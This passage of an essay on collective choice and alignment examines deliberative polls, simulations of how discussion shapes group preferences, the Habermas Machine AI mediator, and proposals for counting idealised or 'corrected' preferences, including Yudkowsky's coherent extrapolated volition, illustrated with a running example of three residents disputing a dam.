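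People might also have ended up with more orderly rankings by copying politicians they liked. To test this, List and colleagues compared participants by how many factual questions they could answer at the end. S rose by 0.147 among the better informed and by 0.052 among the rest. On the prominent issues, it rose by 0.081 among the better informed and fell by 0.106 among the rest. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed tax sharing first. In both groups, most or all of the rise on tax sharing came during the part of the weekend when they were discussing it. These results are good evidence that the discussions had an effect, and that the effect wasn't only copying.

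This is weaker evidence that the discussions led people to better preferences. Participants who know more at the end may differ from the others in many ways besides what they learned. A briefing booklet that presents every option as a trade-off between cost and clean air could also give people a common ordering before the discussion starts, and in that case the booklet's writers chose the trade-off. Electricity companies commissioned six of the nine polls. Even after the rises, many people's preferences did not fit a common ordering. After one group had discussed five goals for its electricity company, the best ordering fitted only 36% of its members.

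A later poll, America in One Room, brought 523 people together in 2019. Sahrani, who reanalysed the data, reports that the participants with the most conservative views moved the most, and towards the centre, while a control group showed no significant change. Fishkin takes results from polls like these as evidence that deliberation can reduce polarisation. But participants often have little at stake, which may make it easier for them to change their positions. At a deliberative poll on democratic reform that Democracy Journal describes, people filled in surveys at the end instead of voting, because no political authority was waiting for their judgement.

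### When talking makes things worse

Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated discussions to see when they would help. Each person announces a ranking in turn, and after each announcement the listeners may move towards it. A listener who gives weight *b* to her own ranking and 1 − *b* to the speaker's adopts whichever ranking *r* minimises:

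*b* × *d*(own, *r*)² + (1 − *b*) × *d*(speaker's, *r*)²

Here *d* is the distance between two rankings. One way to measure it is to count the pairs of options that the two rankings put in opposite orders.

Discussion tended to make preferences more orderly, but when people were strongly biased towards their own opinions, it tended to create incoherent group preferences rather than remove them. Sahrani repeated the simulations with 51 people, three options and no ties. Cycles disappeared when the bias, *b*, was below about 0.73. When *b* was between 0.73 and 0.85 and distance was measured by counting pairs, discussion could produce a cycle in a group that hadn't had one. With two other measures of distance, all six possible rankings survived discussion at these levels of bias.

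Talking can create a cycle in the valley. Suppose Cara's ranking is none, small, large, so there is no cycle, and *b* is 0.8. Ada speaks first and announces the exact reverse. For Cara, staying put scores 0.2 × 3² = 1.8, while swapping one neighbouring pair scores 0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 2² = 1.6. She takes the lower score and swaps a pair. Both swaps would bring her equally close to Ada, so she picks one at random. If she swaps her last two choices, the cycle is back. Any two residents' rankings now differ on two pairs. Staying put scores 0.8 and moving scores at least 1, so nobody will move again however long they talk.

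The people in this model never hear reasons. They move towards whatever ranking somebody announces, so the simulations show the effects of compromise and stubbornness rather than argument. Real discussions involve argument as well as compromise, which makes the polls harder to interpret. S would rise in the same way if people's rankings became more orderly through compromise alone.

The order in which people speak can matter too. In *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy used a version of the same model in which some people had more influence than others. They measured how often each person's original ranking was the closest to the group's final one, allowing ties. In groups of three, the first speaker's was closest 54% of the time, the most influential person's 64% of the time, and that of a person who was neither 25% of the time. In groups of 26 or more,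 the first speaker's was closest at least 35% of the time, and that of a person who was neither about 8% of the time. Influence alone gave no advantage in large groups, but in groups of 23 or more, the most influential person always came closest if they also spoke first. Orderliness also tended to increase more when the first speaker's advantage was larger, so a rise in S may partly reflect who spoke first.

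This gives some support to the common objection that confident or high-status people prevail in discussions. Sahrani adds a little more support with a model fitted to 247 participants in America in One Room. The model predicted people's final views better when he assumed that the people others trusted most also trusted themselves most than when he assumed that people trusted whoever knew most about government. He concludes that being well informed doesn't necessarily make someone persuasive. However, he fitted and tested the model on the same data, and it wrongly predicted that liberals would move more than conservatives. He also proves that in several versions of the model people can gain by stating a false opinion, so discussion doesn't remove the incentive to misreport preferences.

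Another objection, from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that when like-minded people talk, they usually end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. He called this group polarisation. It happens partly because people want the group to think well of them, and partly because they mostly hear arguments for one side. Suppose five people all oppose a dam. Each knows two arguments against it that the others haven't heard, and they all know the same single argument for it. After they talk, each knows ten arguments against the dam and one for it. Given what they have heard, they have good reason to oppose it more strongly, but none of them has heard the rest of the case for it.

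Deliberative polls use random groups, balanced materials and opposing experts partly to prevent this. *Deliberative Distortions?* attributes polarisation, and the tendency of a group's members to converge on the same attitude, to social dynamics that may arise in any discussion, and distinguishes these from the effect of weighing reasons. The fall in agreement across the polls is some reassurance about convergence. But List and colleagues measured agreement across each whole sample, which could still have looked divided if the members of each small group had converged but different groups had reached different answers.

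Convergence can be a bad sign even when nobody dominates the discussion. *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?* describes simulations of a group with two factions, where one faction loses whatever the other gains from an option. A third option is everyone's second choice. The factions would want different things if fully informed, so the group can reach a consensus on any option only if some members are mistaken about what they prefer. In the valley, a discussion that left Cara as keen on the large dam as Ada is would be more suspect than one that left them opposed.

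### An AI mediator

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues published tests of the Habermas Machine, an AI system that looks for common ground between people who disagree. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of communication and consensus. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses a voting rule to combine the predicted rankings and gives the group the winning drafts. The participants rank these and write criticisms of their favourite. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, which the participants also rank.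 The procedure takes about 15 minutes.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 5,734 people took part, all of them UK residents. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the machine's statements to those written by people acting as mediators. The machine took seconds, compared with several minutes for the human mediators. The developers removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, and found that the simulated election mattered most. This way of reaching agreement therefore depends heavily on an aggregation rule applied to predictions of what people will accept. Its fairness depends on predicting everyone's preferences equally well, and Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may do this less well for people who don't naturally write in standard English.

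The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minority opinions more weight than that. Groups were less divided at the end than at the beginning. The developers found no relationship between any slant in the statements and how people's views changed, which counts against the worry that the machine was subtly influencing those views.

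But the developers deliberately left out any check on whether the opinions were well founded. If all five members of a group believed the forged map that showed the dam flooding the school, the machine could write a statement that fairly represented their mistaken view. The participants also never spoke to each other. This protects them from loud or high-status speakers, but Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it may give them less chance to build trust and empathy.

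People can agree on a text without changing their minds. Ada, Ben and Cara could all endorse the sentence "The valley needs reliable electricity and should protect its fish wherever it can" without changing how they rank the options, and their votes would still form a cycle. A search for the statement with the widest support will tend to find sentences like this one. Tessler and colleagues say the statements were informative in small groups, but they worry that large groups might get short, bland ones. The finding that groups became less divided therefore matters more than the finding that people liked the statements, because only the first concerns the participants' own positions. It still doesn't show whether they changed their beliefs or their tastes.

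To include more people, Tessler and colleagues suggest building up statements in stages. A thousand residents would sit at a hundred virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each group of ten tables, and then for all ten groups together. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage. However, if each table's statement counts once, the result may depend on who sits where, as it did with the nine voters in three districts. A resident who endorsed her own table's statement may also not recognise her view in the final one.

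Critics have objected to the machine's aim as well as its methods. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argued in 2025 that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion, and that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be organised around consensus. Palomo Hernández pointed out that the choices of training data, target and aggregation method each build in a view of what deliberation is for. These objections apply less when a human mediator uses the machine for first drafts, a use Tessler and colleagues also suggest, because the group can then reject both the draft and its aim.

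*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. This reluctance is a barrier to using AI mediators, though the study didn't test what a mediator would produce. If sceptics stay away, the remaining group won't represent everyone who has to live with the decision.

*Habermolt* (2026) identifies another limit. However fast the mediator works, participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper's subtitle mentions delegating deliberation to AI representatives. If Cara sent a representative that knew her views, it might negotiate a good compromise for her, but she and Ada wouldn't have heard each other's reasons. They might get an agreed text without either of them changing what she wants, which would be closer to bargaining than to deliberation.

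### Telling whether people moved for good reasons

Suppose Ben opposed the dam before a discussion and supports it afterwards. Before the discussion, he put the chance of the fish dying at 0.5. The organisers could first ask for his new estimate. If it is 0.3, his change of belief is enough to explain his change of side, and they can ask what evidence changed his estimate and check whether it is sound. If it is still 0.5, either he has come to value the outcomes differently or he is going along with the others. Asking him again in private would help to show which, since someone who is only going along with the group may vote differently in a secret ballot.

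A change in what Ben values needn't be a bad sign. Ada might have described a winter without heating, and he might have realised that he had never thought much about her situation. A survey of the river couldn't confirm or refute that kind of change. The organisers can still ask whether he understands what he is giving up, and whether he would stand by his new view after hearing Cara's reply.

Experiments can test for influences that shouldn't matter. If the organisers run many groups and choose the first speaker at random, the groups' conclusions shouldn't consistently favour the first speaker's view. They can test the influence of status by hiding people's occupations from some groups but not others. A comparison group could read the briefing materials without discussing them. If its members changed their preferences as much as the others did, the reading probably caused most of the change.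 If only the groups that talked changed, the cause could be new arguments or social pressure, and the organisers would need to look at what people said to tell which.

Participants' own impressions can't show whether a discussion changed their preferences for good reasons. In the experiments on AI persuasion, people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. The organisers could instead check the factual claims made in a discussion, tell everyone which were false, and ask for their rankings again. Anyone who changes back had probably relied on a falsehood. Asking again months later is less informative than it seems, since people may drop a view because the pressure to hold it has gone or because they have forgotten a good reason for it.

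After all of this, Cara might still want the river left alone. She has heard from Ada and the engineers and corrected two mistakes about the size of the reservoir, and she now prefers the small dam to the large one. The cycle is gone and the small dam will win the vote, but the discussion has given her no reason to be pleased with that result.

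## Counting the preferences people would have

Cara has now heard the case for the dam and still wants the river left alone. A planner who can't change Cara's mind, or thinks it would be wrong to try, can instead count the preferences the residents would have if they knew more, reasoned better or were kinder. An earlier planner did this when counting Ben as a supporter of the dam.

Such a correction can reverse a decision. If all three residents put the chance of the fish dying at 0.5, the dam's total value is −2.5. If the planner has good evidence that the chance is only 0.1 and uses that figure instead, the total is 5.1 and the dam goes ahead, although nobody in the valley has changed their mind.

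### What a planner might correct

People usually want a thing for a reason, and the reason may rest on a mistake. A patient who asks for a medicine wants to get well, so giving her one that would make her worse doesn't give her what she wants. In 1977 Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in behaviour, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He thought that counting true preferences still left each person the judge of their own good, because the correction serves that person's own aims.

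In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt went further and asked which desires would survive if a person repeatedly brought the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy and excluded praise, blame and other pressure from it. It can change tastes as well as beliefs. Suppose Ben dislikes lakes because he nearly drowned in one as a child. If he often pictured the shallow, fenced edge of the new reservoir, the dislike might wear off, and Brandt would then call the dislike irrational.

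Economists have concentrated on errors in reasoning. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) takes the term "preference purification" from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. A planner who purifies preferences works out what people would have chosen if some psychological quirk hadn't distorted their reasoning. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made "nudges" popular, appeal to the choices people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This approach is attractive because the planner can claim to help people by their own standards.

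Harsanyi also wanted to exclude some preferences even if they were well informed, such as those that come from sadism, envy or malice. He argued that utilitarians count other people's preferences out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't require helping that person to hurt another. This exclusion is narrower than Dworkin's, which covers all preferences about what other people get. It would leave Cara's attachment to the river in the sum.

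In a 1986 essay, Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering preferences". He contrasted it with a bill of rights, which lets every preference into the calculation and then forbids certain results. Laundering removes malicious preferences before the adding up, so they don't count however many people hold them. A bill of rights protects people only from the injuries it lists. But laundering, unlike a bill of rights, requires someone to look into motives, which are easy to disguise. If Cara complains that the dam will make Ada rich, she may be envious, or she may think that Ada is getting an unfair share.

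The case for excluding malice differs from the case for correcting people's information and reasoning. Those two corrections are supposed to give people more of what they themselves want. Excluding malice doesn't do this for the malicious, because a sadist who knows every fact and reasons perfectly is still a sadist. A planner who disregards his cruel preferences does so for the sake of his victims.

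### Knowing what every life is like

Cara would have to know what life is like both by the river and in a city before Brandt's method could show which would be better for her. In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel argued that no single viewpoint could take in all the lives open to a person. What some lives are like depends on what the person living them doesn't know. Someone who has tried every alternative can't experience the life of a person who grew up in an Amish community and has barely heard of the alternatives.

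Perhaps Cara could live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But the person who remembered a dozen lives would be unlike anyone who had lived just one of them, and it isn't clear why Cara should defer to her verdict. Sobel also thought that such a person might see an ordinary life much as we see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that it was hardly worth living.

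This objection is strong against comparisons of whole lives, and against the idea that each person already has one complete set of informed preferences that could be discovered. It hardly affects Ben's case, where the planner only has to replace one probability with a better one.

### Mistakes with no correct answer

Removing errors from people's reasoning works only if they would still have a definite preference without those errors. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12, although both groups were choosing whether to go home with a mug or with money. The difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from it which valuation is mistaken.

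The same thing could happen with the river. Suppose Cara would want $700 to give it up but would pay only $300 to save it, and the dam is worth $500 to Ada and Ben together. The planner should build if the river's true value to Cara is $300, but not if it is $700. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose discarding choices people made while their attention or judgement was impaired, and ranking options only where the remaining choices agree. Neither of Cara's answers shows any impairment, so the planner would have to keep both. Because the $500 at stake lies between her two figures, her answers conflict on whether to build, and the proposal can't rank the two options.

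Savage once found a similar inconsistency in his own preferences. The economist Maurice Allais had asked him to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. Savage later set out the prizes as if they depended on a draw from a hundred lottery tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
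| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage had preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. But tickets 12 to 100 make no difference within either pair, and on the other eleven tickets the two choices are identical, so nobody who follows expected utility theory can have both preferences. He kept the theory and gave up his preference for Gamble 4. Someone else could become equally consistent by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. So a planner who had a person's two original answers, and couldn't ask about them, would know that one of them would have to change but wouldn't know which one.

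Infante and colleagues think purification assumes an "inner rational agent", a chooser with complete and consistent preferences trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. To test the assumption, they imagine Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They give him the intelligence of Einstein, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. This SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't settle which he values more, he can still take whichever is more prominent without making an error in reasoning. Removing Joe's errors therefore needn't uncover a stable preference.

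*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends a form of purification that doesn't require an inner agent. It separates procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. A planner could then look for a coherent set of preferences without supposing that some hidden part of Joe already holds it. This answers the psychological complaint, but the gambles show that there may be more than one coherent set. Hausman doubts that sound reasoning always produces a complete ranking, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in *On the Econ within* that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack.

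They also accept that some mistakes are clear. When several suppliers sell exactly the same energy on complicated tariffs, customers often fail to choose the cheapest. Price ranks these options regardless of anyone's perceptions. Likewise, the planner could safely correct the residents if they misread a contract and chose the more expensive of two identical dams, but no ranking of electricity and a free-flowing river is independent of perceptions in this way.

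### Whoever picks the corrections

Even when each correction is defensible, the choice among them can determine the result. The prude and the lewd reader from the earlier example show this well. Suppose all of the lewd reader's pleasure in making the prude read the book is malicious, and the prude's wish to keep the book from him isn't. With the same numbers as before, the totals are:

| Preferences counted | Prude reads it | Lewd reader reads it | Nobody reads it |
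|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Only those about one's own reading (Dworkin) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| All except malicious ones (Harsanyi) | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Each row has a different winner, so a planner who wanted any of the three outcomes could pick the row that produces it and cite a respectable philosopher in support.

Applying one rule unevenly has a similar effect. When the chance of the fish dying is 0.4, the dam's total value is −0.6. Suppose 1 unit of Cara's opposition is envy of Ada, and 1 unit of Ada's support is pleasure at seeing Cara lose. If the planner examines only Cara's motives and excludes her envy, the total rises to 0.4 and the dam goes ahead. If the planner examines both women's motives and excludes both units, the total stays at −0.6.

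In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) raises the problem for AI systems that learn values from human behaviour. Designers must decide whether to include the behaviour of sociopaths, or of people they consider unreasonable, and even people who behave typically can be mistaken about what is right. He therefore thinks the values should be chosen through a fair process, so that some people don't impose their views on others. For the residents, a fair process would at least mean agreeing on the corrections before anyone has calculated how each would affect the decision about the dam.

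### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies corrections of this kind to all of humanity. Yudkowsky proposes a goal for a hypothetical AI system far more capable than people. The system would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together, and it would act where those wishes agreed.

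Yudkowsky illustrates correcting beliefs with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. It is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help him. Correcting character is more ambitious. Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but he actually hates Steve and has made up the justification. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of what Fred wants. Harsanyi would leave it out whatever Fred thought of his own hatred. Yudkowsky relies on Fred's wish to be different, so a man who was content to hate would be a harder case for him.

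Predicted wishes may be unclear, and Yudkowsky uses three measures of this:

- Spread is how unpredictable the wish is.
- Muddle is how far it contradicts itself, as when a person wouldn't want a banana if they had one but would complain if they didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now.

Under his original rules for disagreement, a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The system needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand, the system might stop anyone from destroying cheesecake, but it shouldn't urge people to fill their lives with it. Where humanity's wishes depend on decisions people haven't made yet, it should leave the options open. If the predictions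 are too chaotic to use, it should call a programmer or shut down safely.

In the valley, suppose Ada's extrapolated wish is still for the dam and Cara's is still for the river, and both are strong and clear. The wishes don't cohere, so under these rules the system wouldn't build the dam. Cara gets what she wants, but only because the river is already there. Like a supermajority rule, caution about acting favours whoever likes things as they are.

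Yudkowsky then revised the rules in the same document. He decided he had confused a good society to live in with a starting procedure for deciding what should come next. If the starting procedure always required compromise, people might never manage to replace a bad first version, so a strong enough win might have to be grounds for rewriting it entirely. He demoted the rules about coherence to auxiliary rules, which the starting procedure might leave out.

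This weakens the protection for minorities. Yudkowsky considers it a real possibility that 80% of people would turn out to be selfish when extrapolated and vote to exclude the other 20%. He refuses to prevent this with a list of rights, because its writers would be imposing their own morality on everyone and would probably get some of it wrong. Instead, the programmers could appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could stop the system but not steer it.

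He also argues against starting with a separate outcome for each person, because a collective procedure could choose separate outcomes later, but separate individuals would have no way to rewrite the rules that separated them. He admits that different reasonable starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each of which might be the best by its own standard. The programmers would then greatly influence the result, even if none of them wanted to.

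### Whether the wishes would converge

Yudkowsky hopes, but isn't sure, that extrapolation would bring out the best in people. He guesses that the more obvious a need is, the more likely people's wishes are to agree. People who disagree about almost everything else would presumably still want to survive.

We shouldn't expect knowledge alone to do more than that, since Ada and Cara would still be on opposite sides even with a perfect forecast for the fish. Discussion doesn't reliably produce agreement either, as the deliberative polls showed, though a weekend of discussion allows far less growth than Yudkowsky has in mind.

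Wei Dai, the forum writer who raised the problem of whose preferences a future AI should count, suspects that many AI researchers assume other people share their own attitude to morality. These researchers think they may be confused about it and are eager to reason their way out. Dai thinks this is true of moral philosophers and few other people. He finds most people closer to the writer Will Storr's account, in which morality is largely a game where people gain status by displaying virtue, and each group has its own idea of virtue. Someone playing this game might ask an AI adviser to make them more moral, and partly mean that they want fewer doubts about what they already believe. If an AI did this for the members of two hostile groups, they would become more like the people they wished to be, and the groups' views would move further apart.

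One commenter replied that philosophers play for status too, in a group that awards it differently. The commenter thought that people's real values are largely genetic and fixed, and that the status game affects only which values they claim to have. Dai asked for evidence, but the commenter had not yet written out the case. If the claim is right, reflection might remove some pretended disagreements but couldn't remove real ones. The commenter didn't rely on convergence anyway, and suggested that an AI could strike a bargain in which everyone got a private utopia. This proposal has the same difficulties as the earlier ones based on bargaining and separate outcomes.

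Another commenter did expect some convergence, because they believed that well-being is objective and measurable and that a capable, honest AI would tell people so if they asked. But this would lead to convergence only if people asked and cared about the answer, and someone who had asked to have fewer doubts might do neither.

### Changes that make nobody better informed

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats informed preferences as a partial solution. They work when a person's preferences change through learning, because the later ones are better informed. They may also work when preferences change through careful reflection. But people's values also drift or adapt to what is available, and some people change theirs on purpose, for instance by practising an art so that they can appreciate it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences changed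 in these ways needn't be any more informed or rational than the old ones.

Suppose Cara knows everything about the river and the lake, and prefers the river. After living beside the lake for thirty years, she knows the same facts but prefers the lake. Both preferences are fully informed, so the planner can't decide which to count by correcting her information.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is far from clear how to put coherent extrapolated volition into practice. They would align an AI system with standards that suit its role and are negotiated by the people it affects. For example, when a person finds two options incomparable, a good assistant would help them understand the choice and leave it to them, without pretending to know which option is better. If someone wanted to hurt another person out of anger, the assistant would refuse to take part and might try to dissuade them. Refusing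 limits what the assistant does, as a bill of rights would, so nobody has to edit the angry person's preferences.

These standards suit an assistant to one person better than a planner for three, since leaving the choice about the dam to Cara would take it away from Ada. But the residents might agree on how a planner should behave even though they can't agree on the dam. They could all want it to publish its evidence and to look into everyone's motives if it looks into anyone's.

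### Correcting Cara without changing her

Counting corrected preferences doesn't change Cara's beliefs or tastes, unlike the drug or the newspaper campaign. It also gives the planner less reason to mislead her. If the planner counts what she would want with the facts in front of her, he gains nothing by forging a survey, because the correction undoes its effect. The correction wouldn't undo a change in what she values, so he would still have a reason to change her values.

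The drawback is that a person may have to live with an outcome she rejects because a planner claims to know what she would really want. If the planner had tried to persuade her instead, she could have objected. Ben, for example, might have pointed out that the survey behind the 0.1 estimate missed the spawning season. If the planner only corrects Ben's preference in the calculation, Ben may never see the survey, and the mistake may go unnoticed.

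Yudkowsky would allow very little of this between people. He thinks a helpful friend shouldn't extrapolate beyond what the other person would readily agree to, because people predict each other badly and are too inclined to interfere for somebody's own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his answer. Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to a machine that could predict people much better. But the residents couldn't easily tell such a machine from one that made confident but inaccurate predictions.

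The planner can often show Ben the evidence instead of predicting how he would respond to it. If he accepts it, his actual preference changes and needs no correction. If he understands it and still opposes the dam, the planner loses the best reason to think an informed Ben would support it. Correcting someone's preferences without asking them is therefore easiest to defend when they can't be asked, as when a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient.

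Even an accurate prediction of what someone would prefer can be a bad guide to what to do for them. Suppose Cara wishes she were less attached to places, and a less attached Cara would be happy with the dam. If the planner builds it for that reason, the actual Cara, who is still attached to the place, will find the lake hard to bear. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed asking instead what the improved person would want for their actual self. The improved Cara would know how the actual Cara would feel about losing the river, and might well tell the planner to leave it alone.
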